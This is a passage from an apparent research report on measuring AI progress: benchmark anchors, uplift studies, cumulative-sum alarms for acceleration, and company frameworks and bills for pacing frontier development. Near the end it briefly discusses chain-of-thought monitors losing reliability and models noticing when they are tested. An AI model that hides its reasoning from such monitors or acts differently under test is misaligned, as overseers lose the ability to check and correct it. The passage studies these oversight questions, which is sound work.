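AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 everyday instructions, shows how quickly models can outgrow a frozen opponent. Its first version compared each model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, and used GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 itself won 95.3% of the time, a lead of about 520 Elo points. That win rate has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, which corresponds to 27 Elo points. Guanaco-65B, a weaker model, won 71.8% of the time, and its larger standard error of 1.6 percentage points corresponds to only 14 Elo points.

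AlpacaEval 2.0 made GPT-4 Turbo both the opponent and the judge. Because both roles changed at once, a model's scores on the two versions can't show how much of the difference came from the stronger opponent and how much from the new judge. Running the new judge on the old pairs of answers would separate the two effects.

Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult requests, originally used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 as its opponent. AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* gives results for 72 models against that version, on a scale where 1 is a clear win on every request. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest average, 0.79. According to bzantium (2026), a programmer who added the second version of Arena-Hard to a testing toolkit, it has 750 requests and a newer opponent, o3-mini. The toolkit also uses o3-mini as the default judge.

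Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how much the choice of opponent matters. They had five judge models compare every pair of answers from 22 models to each of the 750 requests, and treated the resulting ranking as correct. They then ranked the models again using only comparisons with a single opponent, trying each of the 22 in turn. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best opponent was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-level open-weight model from Google, and the worst was o3, the strongest model in the group. The ranking based on Gemma had a correlation of 0.957 with the full ranking, which means that 5 of the 231 pairs of models were in the wrong order. With o3, the correlation was 0.818 and 21 pairs were in the wrong order.

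The strongest model makes a poor opponent because it usually beats all the others. On about 500 of the 750 requests, o3's answer was better than every other model's, so those comparisons gave no information about how the other models rank. The weakest model is also a poor opponent, because it usually loses to all the others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated that, with o3 as the opponent, a tester would need 1,372 requests to tell apart two close competitors, where one does better in 55% of the comparisons that separate them. That is almost twice as many requests as the benchmark has.

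A good opponent is therefore of middling strength among the models being compared. A model that meets this condition in 2025 will be near the bottom a few years later, and comparisons against it will then rank the newest models unreliably. It can remain an anchor permanently, but it will stay informative only if newer, stronger anchors are added.

### The anchors of Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where a user puts a question to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced it that May with Elo ratings, and the open-weight model Vicuna-13B led the first list with 1,169. That rating depended on which other models were in the pool. All models started with the same rating and gained points only when others lost them, so the arrival of stronger models would lower Vicuna's rating even if its answers stayed the same.

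Elo ratings change after every vote, so the results depend on the order of the votes. In December 2023 LMSYS switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which relates ratings to win probabilities in the same way but fits all the votes at once. It assumes each model's strength is constant, so LMSYS had to rate different versions of a model separately. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 1,112 and the March version 1,106, but the November version did noticeably worse.

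Like Elo, Bradley–Terry needs an anchor to set the level of the ratings. The website's published code at one time fixed LLaMA-13B at 800 points and later fixed Mixtral 8x7B at 1,114, both open-weight models. Fixing one model's rating stops the whole list from drifting up or down, much as two fixed models set the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The gaps between models can still change, because they depend on who votes and what they ask.

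Those have changed recently. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (the website has shortened its name) describes an experiment, begun in March 2026, that turned 10% of ordinary conversations with one model into contests between two. Since May, those votes have counted towards the ratings. The requests in these contests are longer and harder on average and include more coding. Arena found that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that gave the earlier answers in the conversation. It added a correction for each bias to its formula and began adding the votes from March onwards to the record. It warned that scores might shift slightly.

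### METR's experiment with people

A frozen model can also serve as a baseline when people use it as a tool. Claude Opus 4.6 was the baseline in METR's pilot of 30 November 2026, by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, in which people worked on speeding up a fine-tuning program. The group using Claude Fable 5 matched the Opus group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

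A ratio of hours is easy to understand, and random assignment guards against the better programmers all choosing the newer model. But the result comes from one task in a pilot. Some tasks offer quick early gains and then very little, so the same two models could produce a much larger or smaller speed-up on another program.

Repeating the experiment each year with an Opus 4.6 group would measure the total change directly. Fable 5 came out about four months after Opus 4.6. If every four months brought another 1.8-fold speed-up, people with the newest model would match what the Opus 4.6 group does in eight hours in 82 minutes after one year, 14 minutes after two, and less than three minutes after three. By then the result would depend mostly on how fast people read the instructions. METR would need to use longer tasks, or compare each year's model with the previous year's and multiply the speed-ups.

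The measured time also included only active human work. A future model that could do the whole job overnight from a one-sentence instruction would need almost no human time, so the measured speed-up would be enormous however long the model ran. Published results should therefore include the model's running time and cost.

*We need to get serious about uplift studies* recommends the same basic design, comparing a person using today's model with a person using the next one. It points out that new tasks are easy to produce for this design, whereas comparisons with people working alone depend on old timings that are going out of date. To show how far new timings could drift, *Cyborg evals* gives the example of a task that took engineers eight hours in 2024 and would now take them 20 hours without AI.

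People may also refuse to go without AI. METR (2026) reported in February that its developer study was probably missing data on the most active AI users, because some would not take part if they might have to work without it. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also discouraged people. Giving the comparison group an old model should make people more willing to take part, but by 2029 they may find Opus 4.6 almost as frustrating as having no AI, and may have forgotten how to get good work out of it. Some of the measured gain would then come from lost practice with the old model.

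### Keeping an old model usable

To rerun an old model, testers need its weights (the numbers that training produced), the software that runs it, its settings, and any tools it used. The model's name doesn't reliably identify these. Arena lists Claude Opus 5 separately at its "high" and "max" settings. It also lists a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash dated 17 October 2026, although the model entered Arena's rankings in September. Artificial Analysis uses a model of that name as the fixed point for one of its tests, so the exact version matters.

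Anthropic re-released Claude Fable 5 under the same name but with a new safety filter that passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. These include harmless coding requests that the filter flags by mistake. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that Fable 5's score on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, fell by about ten points to 54.8%. Anyone who repeats METR's experiment needs to know which version of Fable 5 the participants used.

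Some models that set records never become available. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on one of ARC Prize's puzzle tests at its highest computing budget. OpenAI later confirmed that the public o3 was a different model. Other models are sold for a few years and then withdrawn. OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003, AlpacaEval's first baseline model, in January 2024. Testers who stored its answers can still compare new models with them, but only on the old instructions, so they are left with a fixed task suite.

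Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That prevents permanent loss, but it doesn't give outside testers access. For a public record, a company would also have to run the old model on request, with its original settings and without new filters.

The judge needs the same care as the opponent, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that changing the judge model affected the rankings about as much as changing the opponent did. If testers keep every answer, they can have a new judge grade the old contests again and compare its verdicts with the old judge's to see the effect of the change. Human judges can't be frozen, and they may become harder to please as they get used to better models. Testers can check for this by having them vote on old pairs of answers mixed in with new ones.

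Open-weight models make the safest anchors, because anyone can store a copy that no company can withdraw or alter. A tester could freeze one each year, together with its software and settings, and run each new anchor against the previous ones before relying on it. But developers can also test against a public anchor without limit and train a model to exploit its particular weaknesses. Using several anchors from different companies would make this harder, and a sudden lead over only one of them could be a sign of such training.

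## Telling cumulative change and acceleration from noise

Every unit described so far has a margin of error, from a few points on a capability index to a factor of two or more on a time horizon. An alarm turns a series of these uncertain measurements into a yes-or-no decision, so it needs a rule, fixed in advance, for how much change counts and which baseline to measure it from.

### Step, cumulative and rate rules

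A step rule goes off when a new model improves on the previous one by more than a set amount. A cumulative rule, or cumulative-change alarm, goes off when the total change since a fixed reference model passes a set amount. A rate rule, or rate alarm, goes off when capability grows faster than in a fixed reference period, for example 1.5 times as fast.

Suppose a company releases five models, each eight points better than the last, and the step and cumulative rules both have a threshold of 10 points.

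| Release | Gain on the previous model | Total gain since the reference | Step rule | Cumulative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | No alarm | No alarm |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | No alarm | Alarm |
| 3 | 8 | 24 | No alarm | |
| 4 | 8 | 32 | No alarm | |
| 5 | 8 | 40 | No alarm | |

The step rule never goes off, although the last model is 40 points above the reference. A company could also avoid triggering a step rule by splitting one large improvement into several small releases, but splitting it would make no difference to a cumulative rule.

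This protection lasts only while the reference stays fixed. If reviewers compare each new model with the last one they reviewed, whether or not an alarm went off, they are using a step rule again. They can safely move the reference after an alarm if they record the move. In the example, they would move it to the second release, and the next alarm would come at the fourth.

Measurement error affects a cumulative rule mainly near its threshold. Suppose a model's margin of error reaches three points below its estimated score, and scores rise at a steady 14 points a year. A rule that requires the bottom of that margin to pass the threshold will go off about two and a half months later than one that uses the estimate alone. That delay is reasonable unless a missed alarm would do more harm than a false one.

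A cumulative rule can't distinguish acceleration from steady progress, because either will eventually set it off. A rate rule can, but only if both rates come from the same version of the measure. Comparing METR's growth rates from before and after its January 2026 revision, for example, would show a 26% acceleration even though the models had not changed. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months can likewise show acceleration only when compared with an earlier rate measured on the same tasks.

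### Adding up small excesses

Factories faced a similar problem long before AI testers did. A machine that starts to produce slightly worse goods may never produce a sample bad enough to stand out. The statistician E. S. Page, in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954), proposed adding up the small deviations instead of judging each sample alone. The result is the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM. For monthly rises in capability, the formula is

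S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − m − k)

where x(t) is this month's rise, m is the expected rise, and k is an allowance for small excesses that the tester is willing to ignore. The sum S starts at zero and can't go below it, so a slow year can't cancel out a later speed-up. The alarm goes off when S passes a threshold, h.

Suppose the expected rise is 1.2 points a month, roughly the recent trend of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The allowance is 0.3 and the threshold is 5. If the true rise increases to 2.2 points a month, each month adds 2.2 − 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.7 to the sum. It reaches 4.9 after seven months and 5.6 after eight, so the alarm goes off in the eighth month.

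If the tester uses the average rise of the previous six months as the expected rise, the faster months become part of the baseline.

| Months since the change | Sum with a fixed baseline | Moving baseline | Sum with the moving baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.20 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.53 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 1.87 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 4.9 | 2.20 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 5.6 (alarm) | 2.20 | 1.1 |
| 12 | | 2.20 | 0 |

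The moving baseline is an example of Pauly's shifting baseline. With it, the sum peaks at 1.8 and returns to zero within a year, so the alarm never goes off even though progress has nearly doubled in speed.

A fixed baseline causes a different error if the tester sets it wrong. If the true rise was 1.6 points a month all along, the sum grows by 0.1 a month and sets off the alarm after about four years, even though progress never accelerated. The tester should therefore publish the data behind the expected rise along with the rule.

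### False alarms and delay

Real monthly rises are scattered around their average. Suppose each month's figure has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. A standard approximation then gives these averages for the CUSUM above:

| Threshold | Time between false alarms | Delay in detecting a rise from 1.2 to 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 years | 5 months |
| 5 | 17 years | 8 months |
| 8 | 110 years | 12 months |

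A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. If the random error were two points instead of one, a threshold of 5 would give a false alarm about every 20 months. Less noise allows a lower threshold, so better measurement can reduce both false alarms and the delay.

AI data are less regular than this approximation assumes, because the best score stays flat between releases and then jumps. With a threshold of 5, the chart would have raised no alarm between October 2024 and July 2026 on the scores in the September 2026 table behind Epoch AI's frontier trend. This is unsurprising, since the expected rise comes from much the same period. But the release of OpenAI's o1 alone would have taken the sum from zero to 4.5 in December 2024.

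In the Rosetta Stone paper, Epoch AI used artificial data to test how soon an acceleration could be detected. It simulated models and benchmarks over several years, with each model tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and made capability grow faster from a certain date. It then fitted a line with one bend to the best models' estimated capabilities and compared the slopes before and after the bend. With moderate noise, this method detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months if all the models sped up. Increasing the noise eightfold made detection take about four times as long.

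The method was fast partly because it gave many false alarms. When the simulated data contained no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. If testers make 100 checks, 20 of them during a real doubling, and detect all 20, they will also get about 30 false alarms from the other 80 checks. Three in five alarms will then be false. Epoch AI recommends using the method only to flag cases for investigation, and suggests that sequential testing, the field to which CUSUM belongs, might work better.

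### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looked for a change in the rate of progress in real data. From 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, it used the 17 that had the highest score when they came out. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the change, and 8 April 2024 fit best. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards, which Epoch AI describes as a 90% acceleration. METR's time horizons also showed an acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

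A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more parameters, so Epoch AI compared the two using two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. The bent line came out ahead by about 13 to 1 on the first and 6 to 1 on the second. Epoch AI also randomly resampled the 17 points 2,000 times, and the bent line scored better in about 90% of the resamples on the first criterion and 80% on the second. The 90% interval for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times. This is good evidence that progress sped up, but the size of the speed-up remains uncertain.

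Epoch AI ran the Rosetta Stone paper's detection method on real data and found a 1.95-fold speed-up. The paper's alarm threshold was 2, so the alarm would not have gone off.

Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, but its 90% interval for the date of the bend ends in August 2024, before OpenAI released the first of these models that September. This is probably because the fitted line could change slope but not jump. Epoch AI's later analysis gives a trend of 6 points a year for models without reasoning and 14 for those with it. If the first reasoning models were also four points above the old trend, the two trend lines would cross half a year before that release (4 / (14 − 6) = 0.5), in March 2024. A fitted line that can't jump has to bend at about that point.

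Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for such a jump. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and tested how well they predicted the following six months. On three of four measures (its own index, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index), separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly steepening curves did nearly as well, so the data don't show exactly how fast progress is growing.

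The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning test WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts on that test and can't use outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. The measure also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real acceleration. The three measures that did accelerate mainly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

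### Slope ratios and jumps

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview looked for acceleration with a slope ratio, which is the growth rate after a chosen breakpoint divided by the rate before it. The figures come from the company's private version of Epoch AI's index, and a summary of the card titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* gives three of them:

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
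|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The ratio of 4.28 is based on very little data. Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so each point of error in the newer model's score changes the yearly slope of a line between the two by six points. Mythos Preview's score was also unusually uncertain because there were too few hard benchmarks. Anthropic accepted that the trend had bent upwards but attributed the change to human research.

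One strong model isn't enough to tell whether progress has sped up or jumped once. Suppose the old trend is 14 points a year. A larger model might add six points at once, after which the old trend continues, or the trend might double to 28 points a year with no jump. After five months, the gain is about 12 points either way. After a year, the gains are 20 and 28 points, a difference large enough to measure.

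A CUSUM chart can help separate these cases if the tester keeps plotting after the alarm. In the example above, a six-point jump on top of a normal month would set off the alarm at once, but the sum would then fall by 0.3 a month. If the trend had doubled, the sum would keep rising.

### Two readings of late 2026

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

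A month later, METR reached a different conclusion about Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff over about 11 weeks. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

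Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that growth on Anthropic's private index since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI accounted for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thought that other causes had probably contributed to its start in late 2025.

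Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a recent Anthropic system card put the ratio at about 1.7, and that adding unreleased internal models raised it to about 1.9. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could still fit a single jump at Mythos, but that the internal ones rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and agreed that a jump alone doesn't fit, but found that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before fits quite well. On that reading, progress has still sped up, but by less than METR's headline figure.

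A more basic objection concerns the reference period. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the speed-up of 2024 appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company seems to have sped up once, at different times, and Anthropic might have accelerated later because its reasoning models arrived late. When METR included models from all developers, it found a speed-up of only 1.4 times, as would be expected if the rest of the industry had already accelerated before METR's reference period or early in it. METR offers two other explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

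Outsiders can't settle whether AI R&D has accelerated at Anthropic, because they can't see most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions and describe which kinds of evidence were missing. It also said that much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the question.

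Reporting only whether an estimate crosses a threshold can hide more than a redaction does. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version of the same report. The public statement was correct for that indicator, but a reader could not have known how close the figure was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A rate rule should therefore require reporting the estimate and its margin, as well as which side of the threshold it falls on.

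The findings on Google DeepMind and Anthropic could both be right, since they concern different companies, private indices and reference periods. Google DeepMind's position has also shifted. According to The News International, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on 29 November that AI's help in building its own successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

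The public index allows a rough check that doesn't depend on either company's data. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, 11.5 points above the best score at the end of July. The expected rise plus the allowance is 1.5 points a month, or 6 points over four months, so the CUSUM would have reached at least 5.5 and set off the alarm. That is only half a point above the threshold, and the two scores come from different vintages of the index, so Epoch AI would need to repeat the calculation on a single vintage before anyone relied on it. If the sum then kept rising over the following months, that would point to a faster trend rather than one strong release.

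### How to display an alarm

Experiments on climate data suggest that the way an alarm is displayed affects how seriously people take it. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Dubey and colleagues (2025) showed some participants a graph of gradually rising winter temperatures in a town and others a yes-or-no record of whether the town's lake had frozen each winter. Both reflected equivalent warming, but people who saw the lake record rated the impact of climate change higher.

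Across the main experiments, with 799 participants, the difference was 0.4 standard deviations, so the average person who saw the yes-or-no record gave a higher rating than about 66% of those who saw temperatures. Modelling and follow-up experiments suggested that this happens because a run of frozen winters followed by a run of ice-free ones looks like a sudden shift, even when the underlying change is gradual.

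An AI version could show, for each quarter since 2023, whether the best model could complete a fixed set of tasks, such as breaking into a particular test network. If people respond to AI data in the same way, they would notice this record more than a slowly rising line. But it could mislead them about when the change happened. In the CUSUM example, progress sped up eight months before the alarm, and a display that showed only the alarm would make the change look sudden and recent. The publisher can correct this by showing the continuous score and its margin of error underneath, and marking the last month in which the sum was zero, the usual estimate of when the change began.

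## Alarms and limits adopted or proposed for frontier AI

AI companies have used alarms of this kind since 2023 in what they call safety frameworks. A framework lists dangerous abilities, such as helping a beginner build a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company promises once a model has one of them. Thorough tests for these abilities are slow and expensive, so the early frameworks also had to set a limit on how much a model could change before the company tested it again.

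### Twofold, fourfold and sixfold

Three companies based the timing of their tests partly on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase and every three months. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, set the interval at a twofold increase. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests "every 6x in effective compute" and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

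By the estimates given earlier, effective compute grows roughly 10- to 30-fold a year, so the three triggers would have gone off at very different intervals.

| Trigger | Interval at 10-fold growth a year | Interval at 30-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold (OpenAI) | 3.6 months | 2.4 months |
| Fourfold (Anthropic) | 7.2 months | 4.9 months |
| Sixfold (Google DeepMind) | 9.3 months | 6.3 months |

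Anthropic worded its rule more carefully in October 2024, promising a full assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. A model qualified if it had gained "4x or more in Effective Compute", or if six months of better fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. The rule applied to cumulative gains because the reference model changed only after a full assessment. For example, three successive gains of 1.6 times multiply to about 4.1, so the third would have triggered an assessment.

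Anthropic used calendar time for the six-month interval because it could not measure how much those methods added. It had lengthened the interval from three months to avoid rushed testing.

None of these three compute triggers is still in use. Google DeepMind dropped its trigger in February 2025 and said it would test its most powerful models regularly, as well as any that showed an exceptional increase over previous models. The exceptional-increase condition is a step rule, so only the regular tests would catch a series of small gains. OpenAI dropped its twofold trigger in April 2025.

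Anthropic dropped its fourfold trigger in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy around Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. It explained that its capability levels were more ambiguous than expected. A model could come close to a level without anyone being able to show whether it had passed it.

A fixed time interval is easier to apply than a compute estimate, but more change accumulates within it when progress speeds up. At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, six months of progress adds seven points, or 14 if the pace doubles.

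### Thresholds that name a past period

Anthropic's October 2024 policy also contained a rate alarm for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic defined such an acceleration as effective compute growing in one year by as much as it would in "two years of the average rate of progress" between early 2018 and early 2024. It estimated that average at about 35-fold a year, so the alarm corresponded to growth of 35², or roughly 1,000-fold, in one year.

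The number depends heavily on the baseline. If the true average had been 15-fold a year, a 1,000-fold increase in one year would equal 2.6 years of past progress rather than two, and the alarm would go off too late.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly defined Critical, its highest level of AI self-improvement. A model would reach that level if it caused a generational improvement "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" and sustained that pace for several months. OpenAI's example was an improvement like the one from o1 to o3, made in four weeks. A model could also reach Critical by being a superhuman research scientist, which OpenAI treated as the earlier warning sign.

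If four weeks is one-fifth of the original step, that step took about 20 weeks. But OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, announced o3 in December and released it the following April. The step took 14 weeks if it ended with the announcement, or 31 if it ended with the release, so one-fifth of it is just under three weeks or just over six. For a named year to serve as a fixed reference, someone must also specify the two events and which dates count.

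Google DeepMind's reference rate has become less specific. Its February 2025 framework gave the example of AI progress at twice the rate of 2020–2024. The September version referred only to "historical rates". Anyone applying that wording in 2027 could include the fast years of 2024 to 2026 in the historical rate, which would raise the threshold, as the moving baseline does in the CUSUM example.

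The choice of reference period already matters. In August 2026, Anthropic was still measuring itself against a doubling when it said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. METR's estimate of a near-doubling in November used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, while Anthropic's 2024 definition used the six years before that, when progress was slower. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024, and by about 21 points between Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. By this rough measure, that year's progress would have taken about two and a half years at the earlier rate.

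That calculation shows that the same year can appear to fall just short of Anthropic's threshold or clearly exceed it, depending on which past period it is compared with. It does not prove that a model crossed the threshold, because the public index doesn't go back to 2018, the two scores come from different vintages, and the threshold concerned only acceleration caused by a model, not acceleration from other sources.

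### The EU's safe reference model

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses an older model as the reference. The Code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

A "safe reference model" must have been on the market before the safety chapter of the Code came out, or have been through the Code's full process of risk assessment. The developer must know the model well and have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

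- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause large-scale harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- No known difference in its design, abilities or safeguards is likely to raise the risk.

The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that add no material risk. It is also excused from some duties, including evaluation by independent experts.

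Suppose a "minor" increase is one point on a capability index, and a developer makes 12 in a row. If each model could be compared with the one before it, the last would be 12 points above the only model that outsiders had examined. If the comparison had to be with the last fully assessed model, the increase would no longer count as minor by the second or third model.

The Code's wording mostly supports the stricter reading, because a reference model must have completed the full process. A developer could still argue that the shortcut is part of that process, so a model that used it properly has completed it. The Code would rule out that argument if it also said that no model that relied on a reference model may become one.

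Saturated benchmarks also weaken the benchmark condition, because a much stronger model can pass as equally safe. In describing how AI companies make such comparisons, the Frontier Model Forum recommends benchmarks that can still distinguish the models being compared. It also advises consulting experts about any new kind of ability, such as one that could help with laboratory work, even if the model's general scores are below the frontier.

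### Common limits on loss

The proposals of late 2026 go further than the frameworks, because most would slow development as well as trigger tests. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would agree not to cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He presented OpenAI's loss figures as a first step towards such shared standards.

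Pachocki's example of a milestone, which Davidmanheim quotes, is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Pachocki expects these monitors to become less reliable as loss falls, and models to become more aware of when they are being tested. Once developers had met the first milestone, they would agree on another limit and another milestone.

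According to Mowshowitz, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, linked the idea to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies agreed to set safety standards. But the proposal doesn't specify who would decide whether a company had crossed a limit or whether the milestone had been met.

Jared Kaplan, replying for Anthropic, starts from a different purpose, avoiding AI that improves itself without human oversight. He offers to work on shared measures but argues that a complete system would have to make up for what loss leaves out, especially reinforcement learning. On that view, loss could be one of several measures, but a limit on loss alone would be unsafe.

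Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already reported three measures of things other than capability: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. If capability were rising faster, these measures would help explain why and help show whether people still controlled the process, which neither loss nor a benchmark index can do. Anthropic expects outside evaluators to monitor these measures.

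### Waiting periods

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a broader plan in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The plan had three steps: companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators this access.

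*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve later models. The wait would initially be 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it.

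For the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimated the effects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The estimates are medians from a forecasting model, with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

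Anthropic is trying the 14-day wait as an experiment. It is also delaying one pretraining run by six weeks. Lifland's model predicts that this will delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay in abilities.

The estimates for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only "significantly" more capable models, so the result depends on which earlier model they are compared with. If each model were compared with the previous one, the wait would be a step rule, which a company could avoid by improving its models in small steps.

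### Limits on computing and growth

A limit can also apply to what goes into AI research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies record all their computing in chip-hours and cap the share they spend on making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes up 51%. They think strong auditing could keep the error around 6% even if a company tried to cheat.

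Capping the share of a company's computing used for capabilities research avoids the problem of measuring capability, but the amount the cap permits grows with the company's total computing. Cutting the share from 66% to 20% reduces the computing used for this research 3.3-fold. If the company's total computing triples each year, the amount used for capabilities research will return to its old level after about 13 months, despite the cap. For the limit to last, it would have to be set in chip-hours, adjusted for better chips, or the permitted share would have to fall each year.

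Three members of the US House released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. According to the press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the Act would include safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and would let states set stricter rules.

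According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the discussion draft that followed would also let CAISI, the AI testing centre in the Commerce Department, make companies set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require specified levels of human oversight. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use or release, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release.

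The quoted provision does not specify a unit of capability. This allows the unit to change as measurement improves, but also means the choice of baseline could decide how strict the law is. Most of the law's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency powers would start almost immediately. At 14 points a year, the best score on Epoch AI's index would rise by 21 points in those 18 months, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

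Two other bills before Congress rely on independent organisations to do the testing. Hashim and colleagues describe Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act as a licensing system, in which a company needs approval before releasing an advanced model. They describe Representative Trahan's FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. They report that only the SAFE draft directly addresses pacing. None of the three proposals has become law.

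| Proposal | Unit | Reference point | Who measures | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common limits | Loss and other measures | A level that developers agree on | Not specified | Developers hold back until they reach a safety milestone |
| Anthropic's three measures | AI's share of research, oversight, use of computing | Anthropic's first published figures | Anthropic, then outside evaluators | Nothing automatic |
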